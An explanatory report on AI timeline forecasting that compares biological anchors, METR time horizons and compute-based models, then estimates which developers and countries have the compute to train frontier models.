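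### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, criticized the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict human-level AI will arrive when computers draw 20 watts. In his view, the compute AI needs depends on which algorithms researchers find, and that can't be worked out from biology. He adds that the approach has failed before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky also notes that such forecasts, including Cotra's, tend to put strong AI about thirty years away no matter when they are made.

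Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he valued the report mainly as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, and that it was never meant to describe how people will build such AI. He argued that if training with known methods would work given enough compute, and that compute will become affordable this century, then it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is more than a century away. A better algorithm would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive sooner than Cotra did, so Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky's criticism did little to weaken the report as an upper bound.

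Yudkowsky seems right about the median. On Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5x a year, so going from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP takes more than 40 years. A forecaster can get almost any date in that range by changing the weights, and Cotra chose the weights by judgement. The upper bound is more reliable, though it also assumes that compute is the main thing missing. Repeating evolution would also require an environment that rewards intelligence, which nobody knows how to build.

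Cotra's projection of training runs has held up well so far. On her assumptions, a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would use 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, used about 5e26 FLOP by an outside estimate, which would cost about $700 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 4e14 FLOP/s per chip. After 2025, her assumptions have compute growing by only 1.9x a year, to about 9e27 FLOP in 2030, while Epoch AI thinks 2e29 FLOP is feasible by then.

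Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast underestimated algorithmic progress. It assumed that the training compute required would halve every two and a half years, a fourfold reduction between 2020 and 2025. The usual estimate, based on the compute needed to reach a given loss, is a threefold reduction each year, or more than 240-fold over the same period. With her other assumptions unchanged, this difference alone brings the forecast forward by about four and a half years.

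### From compute to task length

Newer forecasts often replace the biological anchors with METR's time horizon, which METR can measure on existing models. METR gives models a set of software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. METR (2026) puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196.5 days over its full series and 130.8 days since 2023.

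Most people extend that trend by date. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, instead plots the horizon against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The slope of the line is 0.694 on logarithmic axes, so models with ten times the compute had horizons about five times as long. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, so compute accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. In a second fit, to four GPT models, horizons were 3.2 times as long with ten times the compute. The post doesn't state the sample size for the first fit.

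Release date predicted task length better than compute did. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope of task length against compute reflects both. Qwen2 72B, for example, used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks. A forecaster who applied the fivefold rule to effective compute would therefore count algorithmic progress twice. One commenter suggested that compute predicted badly partly because METR tests mostly frontier models. Compute would probably predict task length much better in a sample that included small and large models from the same year.

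### What if compute slows down?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model for this question. They begin with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is a function that turns effective compute into task length. In the second equation, which describes research, E is the compute developers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

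Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, and when it drifts away, the equation pushes it back. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If experiments and final training runs keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

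growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (E + C)

The growth rates here are logarithmic, and ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay fixed. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that ε must have been constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

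They put ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay fixed. Ten times the total research compute makes it 7.7 times as long once the algorithms have caught up. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms improve independently of compute would miss more than half of this second gain.

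Whitfill and colleagues checked their theory against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used the same methods for models of different sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The line flattens a little at the top. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

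For the forecast, they estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's figures. They took its future spending from projections that The Information had reported, in which growth slows from about 2028. After 2030, they assume that spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. These are the resulting delays, compared with extending the old trend:

- A one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes about two years late.
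- A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- A one-month horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years late.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. The delays also grow if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, in which case the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

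### Does research need more compute?

This model's most important assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. Because the main version has no term for labour, it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes that staff numbers keep growing at their past rate, and AI systems could increase the supply of labour much faster.

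Events in 2026 count against the strict version. A model released in late 2025 had a five-hour horizon. At one doubling every 196.5 days, the horizon would have reached 40 hours, a working week, in about July 2027. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can already do tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The exact figures are uncertain because the times people need for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Still, a doubling every 3.6 months is almost twice as fast as before. On the Whitfill model, compute would have to grow about 12x a year instead of 4x to produce that pace.

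Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which studied the acceleration at Anthropic, is confident that faster compute growth didn't cause it, and that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration, with great uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He thinks shortages could still slow research later.

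This evidence is contested. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this because most of METR's evidence is redacted. A slowdown in compute would probably still slow research, but less than proportionally.

### Can a calendar do as well?

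Some forecasters leave out compute and extrapolate AI progress by date alone. They cite Moore's law as a precedent, since the number of transistors on a chip tracked the date more closely than it tracked the industry's investment. Progress may follow the date because it depends on a sequence of discoveries that takes time regardless of spending, or because opposing effects happen to cancel out. The usual reply is that if a collapse in investment would disrupt the trend, a moderate slowdown in investment should slow progress somewhat. Past data can't show which view is right, because compute has grown so steadily that it has been almost interchangeable with the date.

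Calendar forecasts have a decent record, though recently they have predicted slower progress than occurred. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how in January 2026 she extended the trend, allowed for some acceleration, and predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and she decided that her forecast was much too conservative. A horizon of one working week (40 hours) in November would be at the 80th percentile of her January forecast.

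A worked forecast shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, and the question is when it will reach 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year. That is a 50-fold increase. With ε at 0.454, effective compute has to grow by a factor of

50^(1/0.454) ≈ 5,500

Algorithmic efficiency starts at 3x a year. At 5x growth in physical compute, effective compute grows 15x a year, and the wait is log 5,500 / log 15, or 3.2 years. If physical compute grows only 3x a year, the answer depends on whether algorithms keep up their pace or slow down in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume:

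| Assumption | Growth of effective compute per year | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5x | 15x | January 2030 |
| Compute grows 3x, algorithms unaffected | 9x | October 2030 |
| Compute grows 3x, algorithms slow in proportion | 6.4x | July 2031 |
| Calendar trend, doubling every 3.6 months | not used | July 2028 |

Slower compute growth delays the milestone by nine months, or by eighteen if it also slows algorithmic progress. Extrapolating the trend by calendar date instead of compute puts the milestone eighteen months earlier than the fastest compute-based forecast. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the time horizon (the length of tasks AI models can complete) doubles every 6.8 months, which matches METR's long-run trend but not its recent one. Choosing between the older and newer relationships between compute and time horizon therefore moves the forecast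 date as much as a severe compute slowdown does.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a more elaborate model that tracks effective compute and accounts for AI systems speeding up the research that increases it. The first milestone the model predicts is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

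The original version used the time horizon to set the effective compute needed for this milestone. The forecaster chose a horizon at which coding would be automated, and a doubling time to estimate how far away that horizon was. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The lower requirement alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new pace.

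*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists large weaknesses in anchoring forecasts on task length. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last, and the two answers lead to very different dates. This approach therefore has the same problem as anchoring on brains, although forecasters can at least compare the horizon with new models every few months.

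The group now prefers to set the requirement using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It estimates how fast (uplift − 1) doubles and extends that trend. An uplift of 1.5x, for example, would become 2x after one doubling, 3x after two and 5x after three. The group also has a method based on AI companies' revenue.

Its forecasts changed again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7x figure, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff,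 became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the group's forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

Compute matters less in this forecast than in the earlier ones. A single estimate of research speed changed the forecast by years, while the projected growth of training runs hardly affected it. The group still expects compute to matter if automation falls short of expectations. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They expected growth in training compute and the number of researchers to slow, and progress, not counting any help from AI, to slow with it.

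### Benchmark hours and working hours

All the forecasts that use the time horizon assume that METR's tasks resemble the work people care about. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they don't, citing differences that METR itself lists: software can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few limit the available resources, and very few punish a single mistake.

On 21 November 2026, Naam estimated the gap from records of how AI performs on work that employees gave it. At 80% reliability, he calculates a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times as long, and the horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much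 more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The gap is therefore not constant, and a forecaster can't correct for a factor of 33 just by adding a delay of about five doublings.

The best reply comes from OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of S-curve through each pair of numbers gives a rough idea of both horizons:

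| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's and barely changed, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. This calculation is crude because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. But it suggests that the agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones, so progress looks fast at 50% reliability and slow at 80%.

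A 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is still only about one-eighteenth of a working week. Part of that gap comes from how the human times are measured. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. The rest probably reflects differences in the tasks themselves. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving its models.

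The gap is widest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline, whereas every model had been clearly inadequate a year earlier. Choosing what to research next is also hard to check automatically, so a forecast of when AI will automate research can't safely rely on time horizons on coding tasks alone.

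## Which developers can train the most capable systems?

At the end of 2025, five American developers probably each had enough chips to train a model with more compute than Grok 4, whose training run was the largest known at about 5e26 FLOP. By spring 2026, only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were leading. Developers need a lot of chips to train a leading model, but those with enough chips can still fall behind.

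### From megawatts to a training run

Outsiders often know little about a data centre except how much electricity it can draw. The largest run it could perform is

C = (power / power per chip) × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds × share of the site

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the server and the network. For Nvidia's GB200, Epoch AI puts the server at 1,833 watts per chip and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes about 2,090 watts. The chip's rated speed is 2.53 times the H100's, or about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Here is the calculation for a site with one gigawatt of IT power, meaning electricity for the computing equipment alone:

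| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt ÷ 2,090 watts per chip | 478,000 chips (1.21 million H100-equivalents) |
| × 2.5e15 FLOP/s per chip | 1.2e21 FLOP/s at peak |
| × 30% utilization | 3.6e20 FLOP/s sustained |
| × 100 days | 3.1e27 FLOP |
| × half of the site | 1.6e27 FLOP |

In 100 days, the whole site could perform about six times the computation used to train Grok 4. It would complete DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in less than three hours.

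The chip figures come from Epoch AI, while the utilization, the run length and the share of the site used are assumptions. Half the site is a generous share for one run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and the other half had to cover experiments as well as final runs. With 20% utilization, 60 days and a quarter of the site, the estimate is 3e26 FLOP. With 40% utilization, nine months and the whole site, it is 1.1e28 FLOP, about 36 times as much. A site's power therefore limits how large a training run can be, but doesn't show much about how large a run its owner will choose.

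If the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's range for those overheads implies between 590 and 910 megawatts of IT power. Dividing by the wattage on the chip's specification sheet causes a larger error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so this would roughly double the estimate.

Different chips also get very different amounts of work out of a gigawatt. The table assumes 30% utilization for all of them:

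| Hardware | H100-equivalents per megawatt | 100-day run on one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,210 | 3.1e27 FLOP |
| Google's recent TPUs, as a fleet | 1,009 | 2.6e27 FLOP |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 754 | 1.9e27 FLOP |
| Nvidia H100 | 688 | 1.8e27 FLOP |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 476 | 1.2e27 FLOP |

The Huawei row comes from Epoch AI's estimates for a single site, described below, and the others from its figures for chips and servers.

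### The world's chips and the largest sites

Chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 4 million of them in the last quarter, but not all were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. A rough extrapolation at the 2.5x rate puts total sales at almost 40 million by the end of September 2026.

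The largest single sites hold a few per cent of this. Epoch AI estimates their size from evidence such as satellite images and permits:

| Site and owner | Main users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
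| Prometheus, Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (6 November 2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, so the higher figure for Colossus 2 is probably a later update. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, because Amazon filled it with Trainium2 chips.

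Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculates that, if training runs keep growing on trend, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. No site in the table is that big. A developer would have to link several sites or wait for larger ones, such as Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. A single run on one campus needs the buildings to share a network, and outsiders can't always tell whether they do.

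### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) warns against treating owners as users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while Google rents out much of its own and uses some of the rest for search and advertising.

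For training, use matters more than ownership. These are Epoch AI's estimates of what each developer had for research, training and serving users together. The last column applies the calculation above to half of each fleet:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | 100-day run on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 2.2e27 FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.0e27 FLOP |
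| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.5e27 FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.3e27 FLOP |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 7.9e26 FLOP |

The chips sit in many different places, so the last column is closer to an upper limit than to a plan.

None of the developers disclosed these chip totals. OpenAI comes closest, having published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this capacity using Nvidia's sales mix, and got nearly the same total (1.64 million) from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only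 42% of OpenAI's. For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips.

All five have grown since, and their order may have changed. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some outside analysts forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. At around 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, each would have 5 to 6 million H100-equivalents.

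### The United States and China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That is less than Anthropic used, and it is split among many competing companies. Epoch AI's figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they can use more than it shows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with over $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. That would buy about 60,000 H100-equivalents at $50,000 each, the cost per H100-equivalent at the New Carlisle site with buildings included. Bare servers cost less, so the number could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the Chinese share much.

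The gap is larger for individual sites. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. The share falls to 5.5% with the newer figure for Colossus 2. Analysts followed the construction on satellite images and judged that a building was running when they could see its cooling fans turning or vapour above the towers. Epoch AI lists a larger Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

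At 30% utilization, a 100-day training run at Horinger could use about 2e26 FLOP. That is less than half of Grok 4's training compute but more than 60 times DeepSeek-V3's, so China has the hardware to train large models, but not the largest ones. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the largest American sites may have more than 3 million.

Huawei can't expand much faster because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts the total computing power Huawei produces at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

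Imports could increase China's computing power much sooner than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so such a sale would have quadrupled the stock that Chinese companies held at the end of 2025.

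Chinese chips are also harder to use than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* blames buggy and poorly documented software, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Developers can still train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The claim doesn't include the number of active parameters or training tokens, so it can't be used to calculate the model's training compute.

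### What peak speed leaves out

All the H100-equivalents above compare chips by peak 8-bit speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for serving AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while peak 8-bit speed had grown 2.6x. An agent works through a long task in many steps, and the chip has to keep everything the agent has read and written so far in memory. For this work, the amount of memory, the speed of reading it and the links between chips can matter more than arithmetic speed.

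iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* describes the calculation. Epoch AI estimated how many requests each type of chip could handle at once if every request had 262,000 tokens of stored context and added about 1,000 new ones. It then added up all the chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and by the same quarter of 2026. The 90% interval for the growth is 4.2x to 5.1x. Nvidia's GB300 came out eight times as good as the H200, although its 8-bit peak is only about 2.5 times as high. The chip generation that includes the GB300 provided half of the world's peak speed but 73% of its capacity for agents.

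This affects training too, because a developer whose chips serve users efficiently can use more of them for training. Suppose half of a fleet serves users, and newer chips replace the old ones and do 1.77 times as much of that work for the same peak speed (4.6 divided by 2.6). Serving the same users would then take only 28% of the fleet, and the share left for research and training would rise from 50% to 72%. In practice, rising demand may take up the freed chips, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Reinforcement learning benefits more directly, because the model is generating answers for much of that stage.

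The index measures potential output, and in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, since the next generation should improve on the GB300 by about 2.2x.

### Is a large fleet enough?

People who say compute decides the AI race may mean that a developer with enough of it will produce a leading model, or that no developer can produce one without it. The record of the big American companies is strong evidence against the first claim.

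Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of AI in the second quarter, puts the cost of developing a leading model at several billion dollars. It argues that only five companies had spent that much, and that three of them had achieved little with the money.

**Meta** had about a million H100-equivalents for its AI lab at the end of 2025, close to Anthropic's total. The essay attributes Meta's failure to produce a leading general-purpose model to dysfunction and changes of leadership. **xAI** built its two Colossus data centres in record time and trained Grok 4, but never gained a lasting lead. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, evidently expecting to earn more by renting out the chips than by using them itself. xAI's total fleet was the smallest of the five, however, so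 it is not quite an example of the developer with the most compute failing.

Google is the more awkward example because it owns more AI compute than any other company, and its lab had about as much as OpenAI. The essay cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini for coding. But a coding survey is a narrow test, and the essay warns against dismissing Google.

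The two leaders have very large fleets partly because they have been successful. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI 386,000. Despite the smaller fleet, Anthropic's models became the favourites for coding, and its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It then reportedly raised its quarterly spending on compute from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Counting a developer's chips after such a success exaggerates how much they contributed to it.

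Microsoft's MAI-2 Base is some evidence that a wealthy company that starts late can at least pretrain a strong model. Mowshowitz quotes a pretraining loss of 0.819 for it. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, that is only four or five months behind OpenAI's 0.76. But Microsoft reported the score itself, and the score doesn't show that Microsoft can match OpenAI's reinforcement learning. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how much compute its lab used.

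### Can a developer manage without one?

Chinese open-weight models are the main evidence against the second claim. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth as much on research and training compute in the year to mid-2025 as OpenAI did in 2024, yet its GLM models are now among the best open-weight models.

Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months since January, slightly more than it had measured in October 2025. The lag varies by skill, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15x a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5x difference in effective compute, and a lag of six to seven months to a difference of four to five times. Both are much smaller than the difference in budgets, presumably because it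 is easier to catch up than to lead.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measure something different. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and ask how long open models took to match the first closed model of the era:

- In the early era, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.
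- DeepSeek's updated R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model in 8.5 months.
- Among models built for agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six.

They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. This is compatible with a slightly wider lag, because the leaders keep releasing new models while others catch up with their older ones. OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 days in the first.

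Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose. They still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks. If Kimi K3's score reflected its general ability, it would be a counterexample to the claim that training a frontier model requires one of the largest fleets. The evidence so far suggests that a developer with a mid-sized budget can stay a few months behind the leaders but can't take the lead.

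Even this mid-sized budget is beyond most organisations. At any given time, reaching a given level of capability requires a minimum amount of compute. That minimum falls every year as algorithms improve, but the compute needed to train the most capable systems has kept rising.

### Will smaller budgets catch up?

Diminishing returns suggest that smaller developers might narrow the gap with larger ones. Under the corrected scaling law, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has about 1.5 times the rival's reducible loss. If both developers' effective compute grows at the same rate, this ratio stays constant, but both losses shrink, so the difference between them does too. Reducible loss halves with each 50-fold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the difference would halve about every 17 months, even though the larger developer would always have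 ten times as much compute.

The same assumptions also give a less comforting result. The smaller developer reaches any given loss later than its rival by

log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85 years,

or ten months, and this delay never shrinks. If effective compute grew only 3x a year, the delay would be about two years. On a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant number of points, the difference doesn't shrink either. Whether budgets converge thus depends on the unit of measurement, and loss is not what most users care about.

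The argument for convergence is strong for a fixed task. Once a model can summarise a contract reliably, a better one adds little, and the price of the task keeps falling. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that scarce computing capacity will push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper models, but that those models will quickly match today's frontier models.

Catching up later is less useful where being first matters, as in finding software vulnerabilities before an attacker does, or in AI research itself. A large budget also lets a developer run the experiments that produce new methods. If the leading developers stopped publishing and made their models' output harder to copy, others would probably fall further behind.

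Leading developers can also use their models before anyone else. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They put the delay for Anthropic's Mythos at about 114 days, assuming that training ended in mid-February. An open-weight model that appears four months after a closed one may therefore be almost eight months behind what the closed developer's own staff could use. This head start matters more if AI now speeds up research. Once a model is on sale, however, rivals can use it too. Engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them give up Claude.

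Developers behind the leaders also need to find chips to rent. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined share starts at 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the world total. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Hourly rental prices for GPUs rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and a small developer with no long-term contract would face such increases first.
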